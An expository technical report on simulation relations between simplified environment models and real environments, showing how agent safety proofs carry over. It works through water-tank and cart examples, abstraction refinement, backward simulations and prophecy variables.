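# Simulation relations between environment models and real environments, and how they transfer safety proofs

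## Background: agents, environments and what a safety proof says

A simulation relation pairs the states of a detailed model of a system with those of a simpler model, so that every step the detailed model can take has a matching step in the simple one. Computer scientists use these relations to carry proofs from simple models to detailed ones. If the simple model can never reach a bad state, and no bad detailed state is paired with a harmless simple one, then the detailed model can never reach a bad state either.

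An agent is a rule that chooses the next action from the perceptions and actions so far. Thermostats and the software that drives a car are both agents. The effects of an agent's actions depend on its environment, which is usually too complicated to reason about in full. So engineers build a simpler model of the environment, prove the agent safe in that model, and rely on a simulation relation to transfer the result to the real environment.

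### Why the proof is about a model

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a verification tool takes a description of the system, a description of its environment and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P in the environment E. Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. For example, a proof that a car keeps its distance covers only environments that behave as E allows.

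One obstacle to letting E be the real environment in all its detail is the number of states, which multiplies with each part added to a system. Thirty-two on-off switches already have more than four billion joint settings. In *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, Ishibashi and Ogata (2026) describe this problem for the sliding window protocol, a standard way of sending data reliably over an unreliable channel. Model checking, an automatic search through every state a system can reach, becomes infeasible for this protocol as its parameters grow. An earlier team that model checked it directly had to limit the window to 4, the two channels to 8 and 16 messages, and the message content to a single true-or-false value.

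Ishibashi and Ogata instead searched a much simpler protocol, whose channels each hold one message. They connected the detailed protocol to it with two simulation relations, going through a protocol of intermediate complexity. This let them handle a window of 16, channels of 32 and message values up to 64, and checking the relations took less than a second. The same reasoning applies to an agent, except that the environment is simplified instead of the protocol.

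The other obstacle is ignorance, and a faster computer does nothing about it. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone everything the other road users might do. Perception makes this worse. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a single equation describes how a camera-guided system moves from one state to the next:

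x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(s(x_t, e))))

The state x and the surrounding conditions e produce a sensor reading s, a neural network h interprets the reading, a controller g picks a command, and f gives the next state. Ideally, one would prove that the state never enters the unsafe region, for any starting state and any conditions within a stated range. But s and h are partly unknown, as is their dependence on x and e, so the paper calls it unreasonable to look for a method of proving this. It instead replaces the perception system with a simpler abstraction. One can then prove safety using the abstraction, but one has to measure how closely it matches the perception system.

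### Environments, agents and runs

The standard description of an environment is a transition system. It has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a set of actions. For each state s and action a, the set step(s, a) contains the states that may come next. If every such set has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and the transition system does not specify which will occur or how likely each one is.

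One example of an environment is a water tank with a valve. Its state is the water level, a whole number, and the current position of the valve. At the start, the level is 0 and the valve is closed. The actions are "open" and "close", and each takes effect one step late. While the valve is open, the level rises by 1 or 2 per step. While it is closed, the level stays the same or drops by 1 per step, but never below 0. The tank overflows at level 10.

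An agent rarely has access to the whole state, so the transition system also needs a function see(s) that gives the agent's perception in state s. The tank has a float switch, which reads "low" up to level 4 and "high" above it. Two states with the same perception are indistinguishable to the agent at that moment. Michael Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a thermostat in an environment of four states, which differ in whether the room is warm enough and in whether John Major is Prime Minister. The thermostat receives only two perceptions, "too cold" and "OK", so it cannot tell who is Prime Minister. It doesn't need to know that, but information an agent lacks can matter a great deal, as the valve position will for the tank.

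With these pieces the other terms are short:

- An agent maps the perceptions and actions so far to the next action. Example: open the valve on "low", close it on "high".
- A run is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that begins in a starting state, in which the agent chooses each action and each new state is one of those the environment allows. Example: the tank goes from (0, closed) to (0, open), then (2, open), (4, open), (6, open) and (8, closed).
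- A reachable state is one that occurs in some run. Example: (8, closed) is reachable with this agent, and no state with level 9 is.

Which states are reachable depends on both the agent and the environment. If the agent always opens the valve, the same tank overflows within eleven steps.

The tank's agent looks only at the latest perception, but the definition allows for memory. Wooldridge shows that an agent that updates an internal state at each perception is no more powerful than a rule that works on the whole sequence of perceptions. The version with internal state is often more convenient for proofs, because one can treat the environment's state and the agent's memory as one larger state.

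### Safety properties and invariants

A safety property is a claim that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. The property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside the set too. This means the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property because any overflow happens after finitely many steps. "The tank is eventually half full" is not, because the level may still rise however long it has stayed low.

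Because a violation always shows up at some definite step, it is enough to prove that no step produces one. For a small system a computer can simply list the reachable states. The tank with its float-switch agent has thirteen, and none of them has a level above 8. For larger systems, and for infinite ones, the usual method is to find an invariant, by which is meant a set of states that

1. contains every starting state,
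2. has no way out: from any state in the set, after the action the agent takes there, every possible next state is in the set too, and
3. contains nothing unsafe.

A run begins inside such a set and each step keeps it inside, so by induction it never reaches an unsafe state. If the agent has memory, each element of the set must pair an environment state with the contents of the memory, because the environment state alone does not determine the agent's action.

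The hard part is finding the set. For the tank, a set that works contains the states where the level is at most 8, and at most 6 whenever the valve is open. The valve is open only if the agent commanded "open" one step earlier, at level 4 or below, and the water has risen by at most 2 since then. One more step with the valve open brings the level to at most 8, and with the valve closed it does not rise. The larger set "the level is below 10" fails the second condition, so the induction fails, because it includes the state where the level is 9 and the valve is open. No run reaches that state, but from there the switch reads "high", the agent's "close" command takes effect one step late, and the tank overflows.

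This set has sixteen states, three more than the tank can reach. Including extra states is harmless and often very convenient. No general procedure can decide which states of an arbitrary system are reachable, so Ishibashi and Ogata do their proof over larger sets that are sure to contain the reachable ones.

### What it means for a model to simulate an environment

A simulation relation is a statement about all the states and moves of two transition systems, and one establishes it by argument, without having to run anything. A simulator is a program that imitates an environment, as a driving simulator imitates a road. A million trips in a simulator without a crash don't rule out a crash on the next one. Seshia and colleagues count such tests as a way to raise the level of assurance, but not as proof. A simulator's code could serve as the model in a proof, but someone would still have to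 show that the simulation relation holds between it and the real environment.

The simulation relation is directional. The model simulates the real environment, which means that every move of the real environment has a counterpart in the model, though the model may also allow other moves. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) describes the relation between a detailed system A and an abstract system B. A simulation from A to B shows that B can exhibit any behaviour that A can, so if B solves some problem, A does too. The detailed system is also said to refine the abstract one, although Lynch and Vaandrager reserve the word "refinement" for the special case in which a function assigns each detailed state a single abstract state.

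A model that allows everything the real environment can do, and perhaps more, is an over-approximation. It can make a safe system look unsafe, but not the reverse. Suppose the model of the tank allows the level to rise by 3 in a step, while the real inflow never exceeds 2. In the model the water can then go from 4 to 7 to 10, so the proof fails even though the real tank is safe. This false alarm only wastes effort. If the model instead limits the rise to 2 and the real inflow sometimes reaches 3, the proof succeeds even though the real tank can overflow.

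Seshia and colleagues expected that, for a car in city traffic, an over-approximate model would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. The modeller has to allow enough behaviour in the model for the simulation relation to hold, but not so much that no agent could pass verification.

Simulation relations were used to compare programs before they were applied to agents. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) sought to define when two programs carry out the same algorithm, even if they control their sequencing and present their data differently. Two programs count as equivalent if each simulates the other, and the resulting classes of programs approximate the algorithms behind them. Milner also gave a method for proving that a simulation holds, which is to list the pairs of related states and check the conditions for each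 pair, so that each check is local. He noted that this method resembles Robert Floyd's for proving programs correct.

Milner had already worked on this at Swansea, in two handwritten memos, the first from 1970. His motive was practical, since programmers often store data in a form that suits the machine while thinking about it in more natural terms. One of his examples is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character with a given string, turning "foo" into "fbarbar". The program moves entries around in arrays, but the programmer has in mind an ideal program that works on whole strings. A simulation makes the relation between the two programs explicit, and once it is established, the correctness of the ideal program carries over to the real one. The mathematics came from algebra, where the corresponding notion was called a weak homomorphism. In the 1970 memo the real program simulates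 the ideal one, which is confusing for modern readers. Ishibashi and Ogata use the verb the other way round, with the abstract system simulating the detailed one.

### Two senses of "real environment"

The phrase "real environment" can mean a formal description, which is a transition system like the model but more detailed, or it can mean the physical world, such as the actual tank and pump. A simulation relation in the mathematical sense can hold only between two formal descriptions.

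In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) describes a model standing between a program and the world. He held that mathematical logic explains much about how programs relate to models, but that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. For example, some traffic lights use metal detectors under the road, which assumes that vehicles contain plenty of metal. Bicycles contain too little to be detected, so cyclists are left waiting at the red light.

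Smith's main example is a more serious failure. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen. Officials thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counterattack followed. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith doesn't think such proofs would let people sleep more easily. A proof would have related the program to its designers' model, which did not include the moon.

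One can always write a fuller description that includes the moon, and either prove that the old model simulates it or find that it does not. This is worth doing because it can expose an omission before it causes a failure. But the fuller description is still a description, and whether any proof can apply to the physical world itself remains in dispute.

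## The state relation and the proof that safety carries over

A safety proof about a model also holds for the real environment if the states of the two are suitably related. Both are transition systems with the same actions and the same possible perceptions. The real environment has the functions step(s, a) and see(s) introduced earlier, and the model has step_M(m, a) and see_M(m), where m is a model state.

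A relation between the real environment and the model is a set of pairs (s, m), where s is a real state and m is a model state. We say s and m are partners if the relation contains (s, m). Usually many real states share one partner, which makes the model small. A real state may also have several partners, and one that the environment never reaches may have none.

### Four conditions on the pairs

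The relation is a simulation relation, in the sense that safety proofs about agents need, if it satisfies four conditions:

1. Start condition: every starting state of the real environment has a partner among the starting states of the model.
2. Perception condition: if s and m are partners, then see(s) = see_M(m).
3. Move condition: if s and m are partners, then for every action a and every s′ in step(s, a), there is an m′ in step_M(m, a) that is a partner of s′.
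4. Safety condition: if s and m are partners and s is unsafe, then m is unsafe.

The start and move conditions together are close to what Lynch and Vaandrager call a forward simulation. Definitions meant for controllers often add something like the perception condition. For example, *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) requires partners to have equal outputs. Ishibashi and Ogata make the safety condition a premise of their theorem instead of part of their definition. They use the equivalent form that if a model state has the desired property, so do all its partners.

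Ishibashi and Ogata also let any number of model moves, including none, match a single real move. This is convenient for protocols, but an agent receives a perception and chooses an action at every step. If the model took two steps while the real environment took one, the agent would have a different history in each. The move condition therefore requires exactly one model move for each real move.

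The model's move must also come from the same action as the real one. Many methods in control engineering use a weaker condition, the alternating simulation relation, in which an action in the model may correspond to a different action in the real system, and the choice may depend on the exact real state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, show how this fails when the controller gets only coarse readings. In one example, two real states give the same reading. Action 0 leads out of the first and action 1 leads out of the second, and in each state the other action leaves the system where it is. The model merges the two states into one, and action 0 always leads out of it.

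A controller that receives the exact state can translate the model's action 0 into whichever real action leads out. A controller that receives only the reading must start with the same action in both states, so in one of them its first action changes nothing, which never happens in the model. This model fails the move condition above, because the real move in which action 0 changes nothing has no matching move in the model.

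As stated, the move condition covers every pair, including pairs whose real state no run reaches, so it can fail because of states that don't matter. For example, a vehicle might have a high gear that only a mechanic can engage. In high gear it would make moves that the model lacks, but it starts in low gear and none of the agent's actions changes that. The remedy is to first prove the invariant "the gear is low" and then check the move condition only for states that satisfy it. The induction below still works because every state in a run satisfies the invariant. Lynch and Vaandrager note that practical proofs almost always begin with invariants of this kind.

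*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds a similar restriction into its definitions. A shield is a program that blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Its guarantees hold only in compatible environments. An environment is compatible only if the shield's model allows every transition that can occur when the state satisfies the invariant and the shield permits the action.

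### The transfer theorem

By the transfer theorem, if a relation satisfies the four conditions, then an agent that never reaches an unsafe state in the model never reaches one in the real environment.

The proof matches any real run with a run in the model, one step at a time. The first n moves of any run of the agent in the real environment give a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ. The claim is that the same agent has a run m₀, a₀, m₁, a₁, …, mₙ in the model, with the same actions, in which sᵢ and mᵢ are partners for every i from 0 to n.

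For n = 0, the real run is a single starting state s₀. By the start condition, s₀ has a partner m₀ that is a starting state of the model.

Suppose the claim holds for n, and let the real run continue with action aₙ to the state sₙ₊₁. So far the agent has received see(s₀), …, see(sₙ) in the real environment and see_M(m₀), …, see_M(mₙ) in the model. These sequences are equal by the perception condition, and the actions so far are equal as well. The agent chooses based only on these perceptions and actions, so it also chooses aₙ in the model. By the move condition, step_M(mₙ, aₙ) contains a partner of sₙ₊₁, which we call mₙ₊₁ and add to the model run. This proves the claim for n + 1, and by induction it holds for runs of any length.

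Finally, suppose some real run reached an unsafe state sₙ. By the claim, the same agent could reach a partner mₙ in the model, and by the safety condition mₙ would be unsafe. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is safe in the model, so no real run reaches an unsafe state.

The proof needs only finite runs because a violation of a safety property always occurs at some definite step. If the violation is a sequence of events, such as taking the same action twice in a row, one can record the last action in the state, so that the violation becomes an unsafe state.

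Without the perception condition, the argument would fail at the choice of aₙ. Even if the model had a matching move under aₙ, the agent might never choose aₙ there, and a proof about what the agent does in the model would then not cover the real run. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a theorem of the same form for AI agents that use software tools. They need no perception condition because their safety proof for the model allows the agent any action at any time.

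The theorem also covers agents that choose at random and agents that learn as they go. For such an agent, the history determines a set of possible actions instead of a single action. The history is the same in both runs, so any action the agent takes in the real environment is one it could also take in the model.

None of the four conditions refers to the agent, so once the relation is established, it holds for every agent. An engineer who changes the agent only has to redo the safety proof in the model. But the relation must also hold under actions that a particular agent would never take.

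Reissig and colleagues consider controllers whose reading is itself a state of the model, and prove that no weaker relation would work for all of them. If, for every controller that works with the model, everything the controlled real system does also occurs in the controlled model, then the relation must satisfy their conditions, including the requirement of equal actions. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) extends this two-way result to a family of relations. How strict the relation has to be depends on what the controller can observe and how it is connected to the system. A controller with access to the full state can use a weaker relation than one with coarse readings.

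Two simulation relations can be combined if one links the real environment to a detailed model and the other links the detailed model to a coarse one. In the combined relation, a real state and a coarse state are partners whenever some detailed state is a partner of both. Each of the four conditions for the combined relation follows from applying the same condition twice, once to each original relation, so safety in the coarse model implies safety in the real environment. Ishibashi and Ogata's proof for the sliding window protocol has this form. When they instead tried to search their intermediate protocol directly, with 32 messages per channel, they gave up after an hour.

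### A cart and a wall

A cart stands x cm from a wall, where x is a whole number, and has crashed if x is 0 or less. Its sensor reads "near" at 100 cm or less and "far" beyond that. The action "go" moves the cart 20 to 40 cm closer to the wall, and the agent can't control the exact distance. "Stop" leaves the cart where it is. The agent goes when the sensor reads "far" and stops when it reads "near". The cart starts more than 100 cm from the wall.

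The real environment has infinitely many states, one for each distance. The model has three:

| Model state | Its partners | Perception | Possible states after "go" | State after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far (starting state) | more than 100 cm | "far" | far, near | far |
| near | 1 to 100 cm | "near" | near, crashed | near |
| crashed (unsafe) | 0 cm or less | "near" | crashed | crashed |

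The start condition holds because the cart starts beyond 100 cm, and the partner of any such distance is the model's starting state. The perception condition holds because the sensor reads "far" at exactly the distances whose partner has the perception "far". The safety condition holds because only distances of 0 or less are unsafe, and their only partner is the unsafe state.

The move condition takes a little arithmetic. "Stop" changes neither the distance nor the model state, which leaves "go":

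- From 101 cm or more, the cart moves at most 40 cm and ends at 61 cm or more. The model has matching moves from far to far and to near.
- From between 1 and 100 cm, it ends between −39 and 80 cm. The model has matching moves from near to near and to crashed.
- From 0 or less, it ends below 0, and crashed has a move to itself.

The last step is to prove that the agent is safe in the model. In the far state, the agent goes, and the next state is either far or near. In the near state, it stops and stays there. It never reaches the crashed state in the model, so by the transfer theorem the real cart never crashes.

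Here is one real run with the model run that the proof constructs for it:

| Step | Real distance | Model state | Perception in both | Action in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 cm | far | "far" | go |
| 1 | 195 cm | far | "far" | go |
| 2 | 160 cm | far | "far" | go |
| 3 | 122 cm | far | "far" | go |
| 4 | 95 cm | near | "near" | stop |

The model also has runs with no real counterpart. It allows the cart to keep moving forever without getting near the wall, which is impossible when each move covers at least 20 cm. These extra runs don't undermine the safety proof, though they would matter for a proof that the cart eventually stops.

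With only three states, the model cannot show how much room the cart leaves. We can find out by splitting the near state into one state for 61 to 100 cm and another for 1 to 60 cm. From the far state, "go" leads only to far or to the 61-to-100 state, where the agent stops, so a cart that starts far always stays beyond 60 cm.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Suppose the floor slopes in front of the wall, so a single "go" can let the cart slide 120 cm. If the cart slides that far from 110 cm, it ends at −10 cm, which is a crash. The sensor worked and the agent followed its rule, but the model has no move from "far" to "crashed", so the move condition fails and the proof does not cover this run.

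If there is no slope but the sensor is so dirty that it reads "far" until the cart touches the wall, a cart that starts at 140 cm and moves 40 cm each time goes to 100, 60, 20 and −20 cm. Each move has a match in the model, but the perceptions differ. At 100 cm, the agent in the model would stop because the near state has the perception "near", but the real agent gets "far" and keeps going.

One can repair the relation by adding a second near state to the model, with the perception "far". A separate state is needed because each state has a single perception in the notation used here. The distances from 1 to 100 cm can now be related to a model state with the matching perception, and all four conditions hold again. However, the agent is no longer safe in the model, because it can go from far to the new near state, perceive "far", go again and crash. The same method works for any sensor that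 gives varying readings at the same distance, if the current reading is made part of the state in both the real environment and the model.

Whether a broken start condition can lead to a crash depends on the agent. If the cart can start at 30 cm, the original agent stops there. Another agent might always go on its first step, whatever the sensor reads, and follow the original rule afterwards. This agent is safe in the model, because it starts in the far state, where its first step cannot cause a crash. In reality it can go from 30 cm to −10 cm and crash.

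The safety condition fails if the model leaves out the crashed state and near is the partner of every distance of 100 cm or less. The other three conditions still hold if the near state has a "go" move to itself. But the model contains no unsafe state, so every agent is safe in it, including one that always goes. In a *Hoare logic and Model checking* lecture, Pichon-Pharabod (2020) warns against leaving out crucial aspects of a system, using traffic lights as an example.

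The safety condition is easier to violate by accident when a model groups states automatically. If a program sorts the cart's distances into blocks of ten, one block might run from −4 to 5 cm and include both crashed and uncrashed states. The model must count that whole block as unsafe. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) handles this for robot arms by replacing the property with one that holds only where the original does and has the same value throughout each cell of the model. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which a neural network compresses each real state and the state's partner is the region of the compressed space where it lands. These regions are chosen without regard to which states are unsafe, so the paper requires unsafe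 real states to land in unsafe regions, but only with high probability.

In all four of the cart's failures, adding the missing move, perception, starting state or unsafe state to the model restores the relation. The agent that crashed in reality then also crashes in the model, where a verification tool can find the crash before anyone builds the cart.

### False alarms and how to remove them

Adding behaviour to a model can also cause false alarms, as it did with the water tank. In a modified version of the cart example, the cart starts at exactly 250 cm, "go" always moves it exactly 40 cm, and the sensor has a lower threshold of 30 cm. The cart now goes to 210, 170, 130, 90, 50 and then 10 cm. At 10 cm the sensor reads "near", so the agent stops and the cart never crashes.

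In the three-state model, the far state now covers every distance above 30 cm. A "go" from 35 cm ends at −5 cm, so the move condition requires the model to include a move from far to crashed. The agent goes when the sensor reads "far", so in the model it can crash on its first step. The real cart is never at 35 cm, but in the model 35 cm and 250 cm are the same state.

You can't tell from the model alone that this alarm is false. If "go" still moved the cart anywhere from 20 to 40 cm, the same alarm would be genuine. Six moves totaling 215 cm would leave the cart 35 cm from the wall, and a seventh move of 40 cm would make it hit the wall.

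One also cannot simply delete the move that causes the alarm. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses a standard construction called existential abstraction. It sorts the real states into groups and gives the model a move from one group to another exactly when some real state in the first group has a move to some real state in the second. Removing any of these moves would violate the move condition. Building such a model does not require a complete list of the real states. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) had already shown how to construct one from a program without examining the full model.

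What one can change is the grouping. The method in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* does this automatically, in a loop:

1. Search the model for an unsafe run. If there is none, the real system is safe.
2. If there is one, check whether the real system can follow it. If so, the alarm is genuine, and the program reports it to the user.
3. If not, find the point where the real system can no longer follow, split the model state there so that this particular alarm disappears, and start again.

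For the cart, the alarm is a single move from far to crashed. The real cart cannot make this move, because it starts at 250 cm and can only go to 210 cm from there. Above 30 cm, it could crash only from 31 to 40 cm. Removing the alarm requires splitting the far state so that 250 cm is in one part and 31 to 40 cm is in the other.

Some ways of doing this are much better than others. Suppose we give the distances from 31 to 40 cm their own state. The cart can still enter that state from 71 to 80 cm, and those distances still share a state with 250 cm, so the alarm returns with one extra step. Splitting off 71 to 80 cm moves the problem to 111 to 120 cm, and so on. On an endless track the splitting would never end, but on a 250 cm track the sixth split, which separates 231 to 240 cm, ends the alarms and leaves a model with nine states.

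A better split uses the fact that each move is exactly 40 cm. The cart starts at 250 cm, which is 10 more than a multiple of 40, so every later distance is too. The split puts the far distances of this form (50, 90, 130 and so on) in one state and all other far distances in another. From the first state, "go" leads back to the same state, except that from 50 cm it leads to 10 cm, where the agent stops. The agent never reaches the crashed state, and four model states are enough for a track of any length. One could also keep the three-state model and prove, as an invariant of the real cart, that its distance is always 10 more than a multiple of 40. The move condition would then no longer require the move from far to crashed.

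Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues want to split as little as possible to keep the model small. They prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a given false alarm is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and their program instead uses a reasonably good split that it can find quickly. The programs they treat have finitely many states, so the loop always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. They tested their program on a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing verification tools had failed to handle. It simplified 144 of the variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error in the design.

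Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, are less enthusiastic about refinement, which they think typically produces models that are hard to compute or still too large, and often both. They would rather have someone who knows the system decide which variables to leave out. Wherever a deleted variable matters, their method substitutes every value the variable could have at that point, so each real move still has a matching move in the model.

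The method first works out which values each variable can take at each stage. In their example of an election with three candidates, the variable for the voter's choice is 0 before the vote and 1, 2 or 3 afterwards. Allowing all four values throughout would also give a valid model, but it would have extra moves and possibly extra false alarms. The cart example gives some support to their preference for human judgement. Anyone who knows that the cart always moves 40 cm can find the four-state model at once, while a program that splits off one range of distances at a time may never find it.

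## Other properties, missing relations and policies computed from the model

The proof of the transfer theorem also covers properties other than safety. For every real run, it builds a model run with the same perceptions and actions, such that the real state and the model state are partners at every step. So any claim that holds for every model run, and depends only on features that partners share, also holds for every real run. With the original cart, for example, the agent in the model never moves again once the sensor has read "near", so the real agent never does either.

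Such claims can also be nested. For example, one can claim that on every run, whenever the system reaches a certain point, every continuation from there has some further property. The logic ACTL* expresses claims of this sort. Its formulas can use "on every run from here" any number of times, together with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". They can't use "on some run", and they can apply "not" only to basic facts about a single state. In 1994, Clarke, Grumberg and Long proved that such claims carry over from an abstract model to the system it abstracts. They carry over because, if a real run has reached s and its matching model run has reached m, every continuation from s has a matching continuation from m.

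Transferring a proof of a property other than safety requires related real and model states to agree on every basic fact in that property. Safety requires only that no unsafe real state is related to a safe model state.

### Claims that something can happen

"The agent can reach its goal" is a claim that some run reaches the goal, and it does not carry over from the model to the real environment. Suppose the cart's battery is dead and "go" leaves it in place. This cart still satisfies all four conditions with the three-state model, because the model has a "go" move from far to far. But the model also has a "go" move from far to near, so the agent can get near the wall in the model, while the real cart never gets there.

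Transferring such claims also requires the reverse match, in which every model move has a real counterpart. Lynch and Vaandrager describe a bisimulation as a single relation that is a simulation in both directions. It supports claims that some run has a property as well as claims that all runs do, but it rules out most of the simplification that makes a model useful. For example, a model that allows the cart to move anywhere from 20 to 40 cm is not bisimilar to a cart that always moves exactly 40 cm.

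### Claims that something eventually happens

"The cart eventually stops" is a claim about every run, and it often carries over from the model because the matching extends to infinite runs. But claims of this kind can fail to carry over when a real run gets stuck. Suppose the cart's wheels jam at 150 cm and its description has no next state from there. The move condition then holds automatically, because there is no move to match. If every "go" in the model brings the cart closer to the wall, the model would support the claim that the cart eventually gets near the wall, even though the real run ends at 150 cm. Safety proofs are unaffected, since a stuck system does nothing further.

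Reissig and colleagues therefore require that any action possible in a model state is also possible in each of its real partners. *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (Majumdar, Ozay and Schmuck, 2020) instead sends every impossible action to an extra dummy state with its own perception, and requires that the system never enters that state. Getting stuck then violates a safety property, which the ordinary theorem covers.

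Idle steps cause a similar problem. In Ishibashi and Ogata's version of the relation, a real move may match no model move, so a real system could make such moves forever while the matching model run stays in the same state. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2018) rules this out by requiring preservation of quiescence, which means that whenever the real system can repeat its current state indefinitely, the model must be able to do so too. Claims that something eventually happens then fail in the model first, where a verifier can find the problem.

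Many specifications let a system halt at any time. In *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020), for example, an hour clock may stop at any hour. Lamport and Merz call this a feature because safety and liveness (the claim that something good eventually happens) need different proofs and so are best stated separately. One first describes which steps the clock may take, then adds the condition that it never stops for good while a step is possible.

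The most common difficulty is the opposite one, where the claim is true of the real system but false in the model. For example, the three-state model has a run in which the cart never gets near the wall, but a real cart that starts at 230 cm and covers at least 20 cm per move comes within 100 cm after at most seven moves. The usual remedy is to exclude endless looping from the model and prove separately that no real run matches an excluded one. For the cart, the arithmetic above is that proof. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) makes such an exclusion part of a "supplementary property", which accompanies the description of the steps.

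### Secrecy

Suppose a box holds a secret bit, and pressing a button prints a 0 or a 1. In the model, the box may print either digit, whatever the secret is. Someone who reads a 1 learns nothing about the secret, because both secrets are compatible with it. The real box always prints the secret. If we pair each real state with the model state that has the same secret and the same printout, every real move has a match in the model and all perceptions agree. Even so, the printout reveals the secret in the real box, though it doesn't in the model.

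This form of secrecy requires that for every run there is another run with a different secret that looks the same from outside. That second run exists only in the model, not in the real box. No single run of the real box violates secrecy by itself, so a method that matches runs one by one cannot detect the leak. A modeller who lets an unknown quantity take any value can easily make a leaky system look secure in this way.

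A stricter form of secrecy, which requires any two runs with the same actions to look the same whatever their secrets, does transfer from the model to the real environment. If two real runs violated it, the two matching model runs would violate it too. The model of the box fails this test because it prints 0 on some runs and 1 on others, so the modeller gets a warning.

### When every run has a match but no relation exists

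A simulation relation is sufficient for transferring safety, but not necessary. For example, a display might stay blank until the second press of a button, and then permanently show 0 or 1. In the real environment, the first press leads to a waiting state, from which the second press can lead to either digit. In the model, the first press leads to one of two blank states, "bound for 0" or "bound for 1", and the second press shows the corresponding digit.

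There is no simulation relation between the two systems, even though their runs look exactly the same from outside. By the start and move conditions, the waiting state must be related to a model state reachable with one press. If that state is "bound for 0", the model can't match the real move to 1, and if it is "bound for 1", the model can't match the real move to 0. The digit is fixed one press earlier in the model than in the real environment, so matching step by step requires choosing a model state before the real digit is known.

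Abadi and Lamport give a larger version, in which a system displays ten arbitrary values one after another. In the abstract description, the system must choose all ten before it displays any, while in the detailed one it chooses each value when displaying it. The detailed system is correct by any reasonable standard, since its visible behaviour is the same.

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that this problem cannot arise if the model is deterministic in the sense that an outsider's observations so far determine the model's state. For such a model, a forward simulation exists whenever every finite real run has a match. The result does not apply to the display model, because one press and a blank screen leave two possible states. Merging them into a single waiting state would fix the problem, and this is probably the easiest solution where a modeller can do it.

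### Working backwards

If the model can't be changed, one can build the matching run from its end. A backward simulation keeps the perception and safety conditions and replaces the start and move conditions with these:

1. Every real state has at least one partner.
2. Every partner of a real starting state is a starting state of the model.
3. If s′ is in step(s, a) and m′ is a partner of s′, then s has a partner m such that m′ is in step_M(m, a).

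In the display example, the waiting state has both blank states as partners, and every other state is paired with the state of the same name. For a real run that ends with 1, we build the matching model run backward from the state that shows 1. The state before it must be "bound for 1", which is a partner of the waiting state, and the state before that is the start. Because we work backward, we already know the digit when we choose between the two blank states.

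The same argument works for any finite run, so it is enough for safety properties. It also holds when the agent is included, because the finished model run has the same perceptions and actions as the real one, and so the same agent could have produced it.

The argument can fail for infinite runs, because they have no last state to start from. In an example equivalent to one from Lynch and Vaandrager, a real clock ticks forever, while the model's clock starts at any whole number, counts down by one with each tick, and stops at zero. Every finite run of ticks has a match, because the model can start from a large enough number, but the endless run has none. "The clock eventually stops" is therefore true in the model and false of the real clock, even though a backward simulation exists. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that infinite runs also have matches if each real state is allowed only finitely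 many partners.

A backward simulation supports claims about whole runs, but not nested claims about which options are still open partway through. In the display model, for example, after the first press, either every continuation shows 0 or every continuation shows 1. This ACTL* claim is false of the real display, where both digits are still possible. A forward simulation would have carried the claim over, so this is another proof that none exists here.

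### History and prophecy variables

Adding variables to the description of the real system can have the same effect. Abadi and Lamport use refinement mappings, which are functions that assign exactly one model state to each real state. Such a function may not exist because the model's state contains information that the real system's state no longer does.

Lamport and Merz use two programs that each output the average of all the integers received so far. One stores the whole list of inputs, and the other stores only their sum and count. The sum and count can be computed from the list, so there is a mapping from the first program to the second. There is no mapping in the other direction, because the inputs 3 and 1 give the same sum and count as 2 and 2. Adding a history variable to the second program makes this mapping possible. The variable records every input but never affects what the program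 does.

The relations in this report allow several partners, so they don't need the extra variable. They can pair "sum 4, two inputs" with every list of two integers that add up to 4. The two approaches are equivalent. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when one can add a history variable and then find a refinement mapping.

History variables cannot help with the display, because the missing information lies in the future. According to Lamport, Jim Saxe found a simple example of this problem and devised a more complicated rule to handle it. Lamport then realized that the ordinary rule was enough if he added a variable that predicts the future instead of recording the past, which he named a prophecy variable. For the display, the prophecy variable predicts the digit. The waiting state splits into two, one for each prediction, and the second press leads only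 to the predicted digit. No behaviour is lost, because both predictions are possible after the first press. Each new state then has an obvious counterpart in the model. Prophecy variables correspond to backward simulations, as history variables do to forward ones.

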